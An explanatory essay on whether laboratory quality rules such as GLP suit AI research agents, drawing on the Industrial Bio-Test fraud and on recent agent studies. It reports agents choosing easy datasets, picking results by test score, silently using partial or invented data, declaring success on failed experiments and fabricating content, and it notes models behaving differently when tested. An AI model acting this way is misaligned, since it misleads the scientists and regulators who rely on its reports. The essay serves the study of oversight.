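# Scientific quality safeguards and the errors of AI research agents

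## What laboratory quality rules assume about mistakes

Government agencies that decide whether a drug, pesticide or food additive is safe rarely run the experiments themselves. They read studies that the manufacturer ran or paid for, so they need reasons to trust those studies. Those reasons come from a quality regime, which is the set of rules, records, inspections and sanctions a field uses to make its studies trustworthy. In the United States, the regime for safety studies that don't involve human subjects, such as those on animals or cells, is Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which has been legally binding since 1979.

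The assumptions about mistakes in Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) go back to a fraud. The officials who wrote the rules had human workers in mind, such as the technician who skips a weighing or the manager who wants a clean result. Some research now comes from research agents, which are language-model systems that plan, code, run, analyse and write up a study with little human help. Whoever receives an agent's output has to decide which of the older safeguards to rely on, and that depends on the assumptions about mistakes behind each one.

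### The Industrial Bio-Test case

Joseph Calandra, a professor at Northwestern University, founded Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) near Chicago in 1953 to test other companies' products. It became the largest private laboratory in the country. Rosner and Markowitz (2023) report in *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* that IBT performed about 22,000 toxicology studies and ran 35 to 40% of all tests done by private American laboratories. Both historians have served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, but the convictions in the case do not depend on their account. According to Schneider's *Faking It*, a magazine investigation from the spring of 1983, the 22,000 studies span the laboratory's whole quarter century, which averages roughly 900 a year.

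Much of the work was very poor. In one animal room, which the staff called the Swamp, a faulty watering system drowned mice and chilled rats to death, and 80% of the animals in a two-year feeding study died. Staff also invented missing data. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, later testified that nobody had recorded body weights for some intervals of a study, and that his superior Paul Wright made up numbers for them "out of his head".

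Keeping faked data consistent took work. A Canadian regulator grew suspicious of some mouse studies and asked for the raw mortality records. Smith then spent, by Schneider's account of the grand jury testimony, at least 60% of his time for four or five months devising an animal-numbering scheme to fit a mortality table he knew was false, and the report passed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uncovered the scheme in 1976, when it noticed inconsistent data in one IBT study and began to look at the others. In 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials. Stump, a director at a contract laboratory, reports in the lecture *Good Laboratory Practices* that reviewers found only 214 of 1,205 IBT pesticide studies (about 18%) acceptable.

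IBT was the worst case but not the only one. FDA (1984) reported that its inspectors had found problems in toxicology laboratories so severe that in many cases the agency could not rely on the studies for its decisions. It proposed GLP in November 1976 and published the final rule in December 1978. The Environmental Protection Agency followed with matching standards for pesticides and other chemicals. EPA (1983) said it had proposed them after learning of the allegations against IBT.

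### What the rules require

FDA's rule, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987), puts one scientist, the study director, in charge of each study. The study officially begins when the director signs a written protocol. Staff must keep the raw data, the original records an outsider would need for "the reconstruction and evaluation of the report". A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work while it goes on, compares the final report with the raw data and signs a statement of what it inspected and when. The records and specimens then go into an archive. FDA inspectors may enter the laboratory, inspect it and copy records, and if the laboratory turns them away, the agency will not consider the study in support of an application. According to Stump, routine inspections are unannounced, happen about once every two years and cover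 several studies each. The heaviest sanction is disqualification, after which FDA can exclude a laboratory's completed studies from consideration.

Complying with good laboratory practice (GLP) regulations costs money. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979) records one laboratory president's estimate that the cost of a long-term rat study had risen from about $80,000 to nearly $250,000 in three years, with GLP responsible for half of the rise, which works out to about $85,000 per study. FDA had no estimate of its own. The regulations are still in force in 2026. eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives their purpose as assuring "the quality and integrity of the safety data", much as the 1987 text did. PRIA's *FDA Requests Comments on Lab Study Info Collection Process* (2026), a policy-tracking service's summary of an FDA notice from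 April, lists 300 respondents and about 1.3 million hours of reporting and record-keeping a year, which is over 4,000 hours each, or roughly two full-time jobs.

Trials on human volunteers fall under a separate regime, Good Clinical Practice. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, first adopted its guideline, E6, in 1996. The law firm Sidley's briefing *U.S. FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2025) calls the third revision, E6(R3), a risk-based framework. Under it, those who run a trial identify the factors critical to its quality and focus their effort there, in proportion to the risk. The revision's principles and first annex took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, and FDA (2025) issued them as final guidance in September. Britain's amended trial regulations have applied in full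 since 28 April 2026, according to the official guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*. A second annex, on decentralised trials and trials that use real-world data, will take effect in the EU on 15 January 2027, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

### A study can be reconstructable and wrong

GLP's record-keeping is meant to make studies reconstructable, meaning that an outsider with access to the archive can trace every number in the report to an observation that somebody made at a known time. A reconstructable study can still reach a false conclusion.

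Suppose a compound causes tumours in 2% of rats that would otherwise have none, and the protocol calls for 50 treated rats. About 36% of such studies (0.98^50) would find no tumours, even with every weight recorded and every signature in place. The quality assurance unit would have nothing to report, because its duties are to compare the study with its protocol and the report with its data, and they don't include judging whether 50 rats were enough.

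Results can also be misinterpreted when the records are sound. Rosner and Markowitz report that in 1975 Calandra sent Monsanto a draft that described one of the company's PCB mixtures as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager objected, and IBT changed the phrase to "does not appear to be carcinogenic". Complete body-weight records would not have prevented that change. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry testing, told the European Food Safety Authority that the problem is who supplies the studies. It said pesticide makers have a commercial interest in a verdict of "safe", which biases both how the studies are conducted and how they are interpreted.

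Reconstruction is still useful. Some of the chemicals IBT tested may well have been harmless, but nobody could tell from the reports, and many of the pesticides needed long retesting.

### The error model of a human laboratory

An error model is the set of assumptions about mistakes that a safeguard depends on. It covers who makes mistakes, how often and how independently they make them, how visible the mistakes are, and what deters the people or systems that make them.

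GLP does not state its error model, but its rules are clearly written for human error. Workers must have education, training and experience, a job description on file and suitable clothing, and anyone whose illness might affect the study must stay away from the test substances. Signatures reflect the same assumption, since they let the laboratory trace a mistake to a particular person, whom it can retrain or dismiss.

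Laboratory quality rules are based on the assumption that serious errors are occasional. An agency that visits every two years and looks at a few studies each time must believe that most of the rest are sound. FDA had some evidence for this. By 1984 its inspectors had found that a large majority of toxicology laboratories followed the rules, and the agency proposed to lighten them. The pace of human work also limits the number of studies, and so the number of errors. Even IBT, at 900 studies a year, produced few enough for a determined government to audit eventually.

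Ordinary slips are independent. When one technician misreads a balance, a technician in another building is no more likely to mislabel a vial. A second person who checks the work therefore has a good chance of seeing what the first one missed, which is why the separate quality assurance unit makes sense. Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if the workers erred independently. People can also produce correlated errors, as they did at IBT when a superior told them what to write.

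Bad laboratory work also tends to leave noticeable signs, such as blanks in a table, documents that disagree, or a room that stinks. Otis Fancher, a toxicologist at IBT, wrote to colleagues in 1972 that he was ashamed to publish what the laboratory had done. Smith spent months numbering mice to hide the signs, and the inconsistencies in a single study were enough to start FDA's investigation.

Deterrence was the weakest part, because a sanction deters less when an employer is willing to shield an employee from it. A fraudulent toxicologist risked his reputation, his job and, as it turned out, prison. But Monsanto, which Wright had rejoined in 1972, gave him merit raises in 1977, 1978 and 1980 and spent $1.4 million on his legal defence.

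Errors continued to get through after GLP arrived. IBT's fraud predates the rule, so it counts only against the trust that came earlier, but the case of Craven Laboratories, a Texas firm that tested pesticides, counts against GLP itself. In 1991 the EPA announced that it was investigating the firm over falsified data, and ENSSER cites the affair alongside IBT as evidence that contract laboratories cheat to please clients. Eglovitch (2022), in *FDA blasts California firm for multiple GLP issues involving nonclinical studies*, described a warning letter to Valley Biosystems over staff training, data integrity and reporting. In *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016), a proposal to strengthen the rule, the FDA wrote that competing priorities and scarce resources limited its inspections, and that it therefore looked to sponsors and laboratory managers to help ensure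 reliable data. These cases don't give a rate of undetected error, but research agents should be judged against what laboratories have actually achieved, since no quality regime has ever delivered error-free research.

### The same questions for research agents

A research agent consists of a language model and the software that lets it run code, read files, search the literature and, often, start copies of itself. A person supplies a question and perhaps a dataset, and the agent plans the analysis, writes and runs the code, fixes what fails and produces a manuscript. As of late 2026, agents can do this for many well-defined computational questions, though people still choose most of the questions and often step in on longer tasks. Agents cannot dose rats themselves or shorten a two-year feeding study, so most of what they produce falls outside GLP's legal scope. GLP is useful here as an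 example of how a field guards against bad research. The answers that follow are provisional.

Errors are harder to trace when an AI agent does the work. A wrong result may come from the model, the instructions, the surrounding software or the person who supplied the wrong file, and there is no individual technician to retrain.

The error rate per study needs its own evidence, but the number of studies matters whatever that rate is. If a hypothetical 5% of studies had a serious error, a laboratory completing 900 studies a year would produce 45 bad ones a year, and a group of agents completing 900 a day would produce 45 a day. The people who check them read no faster than before. An extra $85,000 of quality control was bearable on a study that filled an animal room for two years, but nobody will pay that for a study that takes an afternoon of computing.

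The assumption that mistakes are independent holds up least well for AI agents. Copies of one model share the same weights, the numerical parameters set during training. If the model tends to read an ambiguous column heading as milligrams when the dataset records micrograms, every copy is prone to the same misreading. Models generate text partly at random, so two runs will differ, and two models from different developers may differ more. But a hundred matching reports from one model could provide little more information than a single report.

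Using an AI agent can make research mistakes harder to detect in some ways and easier in others. A language model's prose is equally polished whether the analysis behind it was careful, careless or never run, and a model can produce in seconds the kind of consistent table that took Smith months. Warning signs such as the embarrassed memo and the blank column may therefore be missing. However, the software can keep an execution log, which records what the agent ran, in what order and with what output. This log can be more complete than any human laboratory's notebook has been, but it helps only if the agent cannot alter it and somebody reads it.

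Finally, the rules rely on deterrence, but an agent has no career or licence to lose and cannot be imprisoned. Developers can make fabrication rarer by penalising it during training, but that is more like schooling than punishment because it happens before the study starts. The people who work with the agent can still be sanctioned. In 1979, the FDA told laboratories that the sponsor who submits a study has final responsibility for its quality and integrity, even when a contractor did the work. A regulator could apply the same principle to a company that submits an agent's study. A person would then face the penalty, though possibly one who had read only a small part of what the agents produced.

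## Sorting the safeguards: checks on people and checks on the work

A regulator can still punish a company that submits a study produced by an agent, but punishment is only one of the safeguards in Good Laboratory Practice, and many of the others do not depend on fear of it. The safeguards fall into two groups. Checks on people include hiring trained staff, having them sign for what they do and dismissing those who cheat. Checks on the work examine an artifact, such as a data file, a tissue slide or a report. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the study file with every name crossed out. A reviewer could still compare a table with the raw data, but could not judge whether the technicians were trained.

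### The clauses of the GLP rule

The GLP rule is Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* page reprints it for the university's own laboratories. The table sorts the rule's main clauses.

| Clause | What it requires | Kind of check | What remains when an agent does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and qualification (58.29) | Each worker has suitable education, training and experience, and the laboratory keeps a current summary of them | People | A test of the model version in place of a CV |
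| Study director (58.33) | One scientist controls the study and answers for its conduct and interpretation | People | A human director with few or no trained staff underneath |
| Quality assurance unit (58.35) | Staff outside the study inspect it and compare the report with the raw data | Mixture | The comparison, but not automatically the independence |
| Protocol (58.120) | A written plan, including the statistical methods, with reasons for every change | Work | Nearly all of it |
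| Raw data (58.130) | Staff record observations promptly, date and initial them, and keep the original visible after a change | Mixture | The dates and the history of changes |
| Final report (58.185) | Methods, results, anything that may have affected data quality, and a signed report from each scientist | Mixture | The contents, with far fewer signatures |
| Archive (58.190, 58.195) | The laboratory keeps data, protocols, reports and most specimens for set periods | Work | All of it, if the archive also holds the model version and its instructions |
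| Disqualification (58.200 to 58.219) | FDA can exclude a laboratory's studies until the laboratory has corrected the cause | Mixture | The exclusion of suspect studies, and a threat to the people in charge |

When an agent does the research, safeguards that combine checks on people with checks on the work keep only part of their value. Under the raw-data clause, dates and visible changes help an outsider reconstruct the study whether a person or an agent made the entries, but initials matter only because there is a person behind them. The rule already covers instruments that record data automatically, and requires the laboratory to identify the individual responsible for the input. If an agent reads ten thousand files overnight, the laboratory can name only the person who started it.

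The quality assurance unit also combines a check on the work with a check on people. Anyone can compare a report with its raw data, no matter who wrote the report. But the unit is independent because its members are not the people who did the work. If a laboratory gave the inspection to a second copy of the model that did the work, the unit would be formally separate but have little independence.

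The agent could also arguably be classed as equipment. Section 58.63 requires laboratories to test, calibrate or standardise any equipment that generates, measures or assesses data. The OECD, whose GLP principles apply in many countries outside the United States, makes a test facility's management responsible for keeping its computerised systems validated, meaning that documented tests have shown they do their job. These rules suit an agent fairly well, since a laboratory would record its version and test it before use and after any change. But an agent, unlike a balance, interprets the study. Part 58 gives interpretation to the study director, so a laboratory that classes its agent as equipment needs a human who actually does the interpreting.

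### Training and correction

Training prevents human error partly by teaching workers what a procedure is for, so that they notice when something happens that the instructions don't cover. GLP relies on this, requiring management to make sure staff clearly understand their functions and the study director to make sure unforeseen problems are recorded when they occur.

Training means something different for a model. The developer trains it, usually long before the study and for general purposes, and the laboratory has no say in how. The laboratory controls only the standing instructions and the software around the model. It has to test whether the model will detect an unforeseen problem.

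An agent's mistakes are easier to correct than a person's. Suppose an agent reads blank cells in a table of body weights as zeros, which lowers the group average and makes a harmless compound look toxic. If forty technicians made this mistake, their laboratory would have to retrain all of them, and some would forget. With an agent, the laboratory can add a line of code that stops the analysis whenever a live rat's weight is read as zero, and every copy started afterwards will run it. The code is a better fix than a written instruction because it works even when the model fails to follow instructions.

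A bad correction is dangerous because it also reaches every copy. If the new rule is to discard every animal with a blank cell, all copies will discard them, including animals with blanks because they were too sick to weigh. A correction also doesn't fix studies that have already gone out. To find those, the laboratory needs an archive that links each study to the model version and instructions behind it. Both the correction and the search depend on somebody noticing the mistake first.

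### Qualification

One questioner at FDA's briefings for laboratories said that a study is only as good as the people who perform it, and asked how the agency assessed toxicologists. According to FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report* (1979), its investigators collected summaries of training and experience, which scientific staff at headquarters evaluated. FDA set no minimum education for a study director and did not require board certification for pathologists, who were in short supply.

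Such a loose standard can work because human abilities tend to go together. Someone with a doctorate in toxicology can almost certainly read the units on a bottle. That inference is much weaker for a language model, which may answer graduate-level questions but mishandle a simple file, so it makes more sense to test a model on the research tasks themselves.

A single test of this kind covers every copy of a model. If the model completes 300 representative tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate on such tasks is probably below 1%, since a model that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of completing all 300 (0.99^300). No laboratory could ask a technician to perform 300 trial studies first. Even at a failure rate just under 1%, a group of agents that completes 900 studies a day could produce about nine bad ones. Those could all have the same flaw, because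 every copy shares any weakness the test missed.

The test result also goes out of date. A chemist stays competent from one week to the next, but developers replace their models every few months, and a new version can be worse at a particular task even if it is better on average. New tools or instructions can also change the results. The laboratory therefore has to keep the model, tools and instructions fixed, or repeat the test whenever any of them changes. Steinn Sigurðsson, scientific director of arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, described a similar problem with checks on AI-generated text. He told CERN Courier (2026) that tools for screening submissions exist, but that testing them and putting them into service takes a lot of work for something with a short useful life.

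A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. People do this too, which is one reason for unannounced inspections. A technician who weighs carefully only while someone watches has shown that he can do it, but not that he usually does. A model's test score may mislead in the same way, and a model has no manner in which a supervisor could notice boredom or resentment. Test tasks often look different from real work because the files are tidy, the question has a known answer and the result has no consequences. If the model's behaviour depends on such cues, the score measures only how it behaves in tests, and using more test tasks, even 3,000, would just measure that more precisely. The laboratory would do better to mix test tasks into the ordinary workload, with files as messy as the real ones, or to grade a share of real jobs afterwards.

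### Reputation and sanctions

Reputation discourages human scientists from carelessness, which can harm their standing later, and helps readers decide whose work to doubt. A model has no future standing to protect, so reputation doesn't deter it. Readers might find it easier to judge a model's work, since the copies of one model could build up a longer record in a month than a scientist does in a career. Somebody would have to collect the errors by version and publish them. In 1979 FDA had no list of laboratories that complied with GLP, but it kept a list of those it had inspected and released the inspection reports on request. A similar public file for model versions would be useful, but only until the next version arrived.

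Developers have reputations to protect and can act on complaints. But research is only one of a general-purpose model's many uses, so a developer may not prioritize fixing a subtle bias in how the model fits dose-response curves.

Sanctions have a similar split. Before the FDA disqualifies a laboratory, it must find that the laboratory broke the rules, that this harmed the validity of its studies, and that milder measures have not worked or probably would not. The threat of disqualification deters managers but has no effect on a model, which may not even carry memory from one study to the next.

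Disqualification also has practical consequences that don't depend on fear. FDA may presume that any study from the laboratory is unacceptable, whether it came before or after the disqualification, and anyone who wants to rely on one may have to prove that the problem did not affect it. To be reinstated, the laboratory must describe what it has corrected and show that it will comply in future. This procedure would work quite well for a model version. Once someone has found a systematic error, one that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, it is reasonable to suspect every study in which those conditions arose. Withdrawing the version also stops all its copies at once. But one popular version might have been used in tens of thousands of studies at hundreds of institutions, and a regulator might hesitate to cast doubt on them all.

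The people who use the agents can still fear punishment, though in American academic research they have little reason to. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service. ORI received 446 allegations in 2025 and reported two cases of misconduct that year, according to Travis in *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*. These figures don't give a conviction rate, because many allegations do not involve misconduct and cases can continue into later years, but they suggest that the risk of punishment is low.

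### Signatures

A signature makes mistakes traceable and gives a court evidence of who vouched for what. It can also keep errors from reaching readers, because the person about to sign may recheck the work, knowing that any mistake will have their name on it.

Work can still be traced when an agent does it, because an execution log can record which model version took each step and when. But the moment of hesitation is lost, because an agent will certify that it has checked the data as readily as it writes any other line, and it risks nothing by doing so.

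GLP has also always relied on more than one signature. The study director signs the final report, which is supported by signed reports from the individual scientists, signed inspection records from the quality assurance unit, and the initials of whoever recorded each observation. In an agent's study, most of these people are gone, so the director's signature looks the same but has much less support.

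### Whether responsibility passes to the person who signs

Most journals, funders and regulators that addressed AI-produced work in 2025 and 2026 hold a human responsible for it. Medical journals have stated this most formally. In January, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added a section on AI to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything they generate with AI. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* explains that AI tools can't be authors because they can't answer for the work, as an author must.

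arXiv applies the same principle. Its representative Dietterich wrote, as Research Information reported, that each author is fully responsible for a paper, however its contents were produced. Authors who leave clear proof that they did not check a model's output, such as citations of nonexistent papers, face a one-year ban. Some must then get papers through peer review elsewhere before they can post freely again.

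Ganguly, Johri and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence for academic research*, examined guidance from American universities and found that it also places the burden of compliance on individual researchers. The National Science Foundation's definition of misconduct, which NIH (2026) quotes, includes fabrication that a person commits through AI tools.

FDA has already enforced the principle, though against a manufacturer and under different rules. In April 2026, it sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan firm that had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*). The firm had also failed to carry out process validation, the tests which show that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. It explained, "The AI never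 told us it was required" (quoted in Hubmayr, *What You're Not Told by AI*). FDA did not accept this. Its letter calls the failure to review the AI-written documents a violation in itself (excerpted in Arnall Golden Gregory, *Won't Get Fooled Again*). It also demands that an authorised human in the firm's quality unit clear any output from an AI agent (quoted in The FDA Group, *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*).

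This approach has merits. Someone always decides to submit the study, and that person can refuse. If "the AI did it" were a defence, companies would have a reason to use agents precisely where they expected trouble. But the Purolea case also shows that the approach depends heavily on what that person knows. The firm's mistake was an omission, and a reviewer who did not know that drug makers must validate their processes could have read every page the agents wrote without noticing the gap. The signer's qualifications therefore matter more than they did when trained staff did the work.

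The main objection is that agents may produce more studies than one person can check. If they complete 900 a day and one director signs them all, an eight-hour day allows 32 seconds for each. The threat of punishment also gives the director little reason to read any particular study carefully. Using the same hypothetical 5% rate of serious errors, suppose each bad study has a 1% chance of coming to light. If the director signs 900 unread studies, there is about a 36% chance that at least one bad study is exposed, and carefully checking any one of the 900 would lower that chance by only about 0.03 percentage points. The threat does give the director a good reason to sign fewer studies or to set up a system that screens all of them.

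CERN Courier reports that arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, but would not suspend every author of a paper from a collaboration of thousands. It would leave the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted the paper. arXiv's ban also depends on blatant evidence, which authors can remove by running a program that checks whether the references exist, without looking at the analysis. Integrity experts who welcomed the policy doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

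The law of research misconduct has a gap here as well. ORI's guidance on generative AI, issued on 14 August 2026, does not change the legal standard, according to Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*. A finding still requires intentional, knowing or reckless conduct and a significant departure from the accepted practices of the field. Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, warns that these tools may increase unintentional fabrication. If an agent invents a data point and the researcher doesn't know, recklessness is the only one of the three mental states that could still apply. The proposal behind the 2024 revision of the rules added or revised definitions of both "honest error" and "recklessly", according to the Federal Register (2024). How the rules treat a researcher who signs off on work without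 reading it depends on which of those two definitions applies.

There is a precedent for treating the signing of agents' work unread as reckless. *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, a law-firm briefing, quotes a 2018 decision, *ORI v. Kreipke*, in which the judge wrote that, under the rules of the time, a lead investigator or author could be liable merely for recklessly allowing false material to be included. NIH likewise warns that reckless use of AI may amount to misconduct if it deviates from accepted practice. That condition is a weakness, because if most people in a field come to sign agents' work unread, it becomes harder to call any one case a significant departure from the norm. Funders could prevent this, since Ankura notes that funders' policies help define accepted practice.

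Defenders of the signature can answer that nobody ever read everything. In 1979 FDA told laboratories that a study director need not verify each observation personally, and that a long study might contain several hundred thousand of them. The director had to make sure that the procedures would produce valid data. The human behind an agent could sensibly sign for the same thing, and a regulator could ask to see the evidence. But this answer concedes most of the objection, because the 1979 director could rely on trained staff and a separate inspection unit, while the director of an agent can rely only on whatever checks on the work the laboratory has put in their place. A signature mainly determines whom to blame unless the laboratory has good checks, in which case it gives someone a reason to maintain them.

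Another fix is to limit how much work one person can be responsible for. NIH now accepts no more than six grant applications a year that name the same principal investigator, partly because AI tools had increased the number submitted. A laboratory could similarly cap the number of studies a director signs. If a proper review takes four hours, a director who did nothing else could sign about ten a week, and the laboratory would lose most of the speed it bought the agents for.

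## What research agents get wrong, and how often

How many studies one director can responsibly sign depends on how many of them contain serious errors. The 5% rate in the earlier examples was hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real rate for research agents in ordinary use. The evidence consists of a handful of experiments, mostly on machine-learning research because an agent can do all of it on a computer, and some figures that AI developers publish about their own models. From these, we know fairly well what kinds of mistakes agents make, but much less about how common those mistakes are.

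### Choosing the data and the results

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports four controlled experiments on two open-source systems that take a research task and return a finished paper. Agent Laboratory works through a fixed series of stages, from literature review to report. The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments and develops the most promising ones. Both ran on language models from 2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced several times.

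The researchers invented a task, called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, that no model could have seen in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples, then report how accurately the method labels new rows. Because the researchers had made the data, they knew how hard each dataset was and how high a method could legitimately score.

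The researchers tested how the systems choose their evidence by asking them to pick four of 20 datasets that varied in difficulty. The datasets had meaningless five-letter names and appeared in a new random order each time. Each name came with a reference score, presented as the best result so far, which was higher for the easier datasets. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it picked the first four datasets on the list. Random selection would do that about once in 4,845 runs. Removing the reference scores made little difference (79.6%).

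The AI Scientist v2 did respond to the scores. Without them, it chose datasets fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty. With them, the share of its choices in the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1%, while the share of hard datasets fell from 18.2% to 9.0%.

Choosing the first four datasets on the list did no harm in the experiment because the order was random. Real lists are usually alphabetical or put popular items first, so every copy of the agent might test the same four datasets and skip the other sixteen. A preference for easy datasets is more misleading because it makes a method look better than it is, and a reader who sees four good results may not know that harder datasets were available.

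Another experiment tested whether the systems cheated by using the test data, which researchers set aside to measure a finished method. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random without telling the systems. No method can predict random flips, so a system that hadn't used the test labels could score at most about 80% or 70%, and a higher score would suggest that it had used them.

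Neither system peeked, but in two of its 20 runs Agent Laboratory used only part of the data or invented a new dataset, and neither paper disclosed it. The AI Scientist v2 did something similar in five of its 20 runs, and its papers sometimes failed to mention it. Three of those five reported 100% accuracy, which was practically impossible on the real data. In total, this happened in 7 of 40 runs (17.5%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The reason recorded in the logs of the run with the invented dataset was faster training or prototyping. A human programmer might also test code on a small made-up dataset, but would normally switch to the real one before writing the paper.

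In the third experiment, the researchers gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the data so that one gave worse results. They found no sign that either system favoured the measure with better results. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure came first in the instructions. When the shape-based measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and when the colour-based measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both with a measure of its own.

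The last experiment tested how the systems choose which results to report. The researchers took sets of five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst, and swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Validation data are the examples meant for choosing between methods, so the swap should not have affected the choice. Agent Laboratory chose the top candidate 78.5% of the time before the swap and 43.5% afterwards. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the bottom candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards.

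Choosing a method by its test score inflates the result even when nobody intends to deceive. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and the test has 1,000 items. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.5 points. If these chance variations are independent, the best of the five will score about 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 3.6 points too high. A better language model would not necessarily fix this, because the fault lies in software that lets the selection step use test scores. The remedy is to remove that step's access to the scores.

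These experiments cover only two systems and an artificial task, so the percentages do not carry over to other agents. The kinds of error still matter because most leave no trace in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues also found that an automated auditor caught far more of these errors when it had the logs and code.

### Weak evidence and abandoned plans

Stronger agents have made a different kind of mistake. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and authors who had spent months on the same questions could grade the results. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's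 weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data loses accuracy because new data differ from the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments.

The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced two complete papers. The graders rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

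The agents' main mistake was drawing conclusions too early. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration, but settled on one method after five. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and dropped them all after small tests, within 14 hours. It then argued that no such alarm could exist, though it had more than 100 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy. Like the 50-rat study that was too small to detect a rare tumour, the paper might still have passed a quality assurance inspection.

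Kirgis and colleagues list five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs.
- They did not find creative ways around flaws in their research design.
- They did not go back and start again when an approach had failed.
- They managed time and money badly, and left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They lost track of instructions as the work went on. Both papers broke the length limit, and only one agent used the paid review it had been given.

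Criticism did not help the agents much. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections as the human graders did later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to replace the experiments.

The researchers then repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different developer, running on that developer's own software. The model found a more realistic dataset, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

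Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answers to the same questions, which could have made them harsher. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have encouraged the negative conclusion. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They released the graders' reviews so that others can check the verdicts. Both developers have since released newer flagship models, so the scores may already understate what agents can do.

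Weaker models abandoned their plans more drastically. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning project from idea to paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and evaluation, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code and the papers. Newer models have replaced all three. Three of the attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research with AI systems as lead authors, which accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

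One failed project was meant to combine two existing methods for planning under uncertainty. When training hit a time limit after only 1% of its steps, the coding agent treated the slowness as a fault and rewrote the program around a simpler, standard method. The new program might run, but it would no longer test the original idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. It can mislead a reader who sees only the plan and the results, because each can look fine on its own.

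Their list includes five more failures. The models fell back on outdated software and standard data formats from their training, even when the instructions said otherwise. They forgot earlier decisions in long projects. They declared success when the experiment had plainly failed. They lacked practical knowledge of the field, and in one case tested a hypothesis even though the baseline method was performing 95% below its established level. They also designed weak experiments, such as one that relied on a single random starting point. Even in the successful project, some degenerate output went unnoticed until a person stepped in.

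The list comes from four projects with one implementation each, and Trehan and Chopra did not measure how often each failure occurred. Still, the list overlaps with the failures of the newer agents. In both studies, the agents lost track of instructions in long tasks and misjudged what an experiment could prove.

### Invented content

Some agents write reports from published sources instead of running experiments. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,000 such reports in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* The systems that wrote them included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, both built on models that their developers have since replaced. The researchers used five language models to propose categories of failure, which human experts helped refine into a list of 14 called DEFT.

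The most common failure, at 18.95% of the total, was "strategic content fabrication," the researchers' term for unsupported facts, methods or references that look professional. Failure to gather enough outside information was second, at 16.30%, and failure to check important or conflicting information accounted for 8.72%. Misunderstanding the request accounted for 10.55%, so most failures came after the agent had understood what the user wanted.

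The 18.95% is the share of failures that involve invented content, not the share of reports. A single report can contain several failures, so the share of affected reports could be higher or lower. The word "strategic" suggests an intention that a study of finished reports cannot establish. The classification seems reasonably consistent. When Gemini 2.5 Flash and human experts sorted the failures of two systems into the three broad groups, their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

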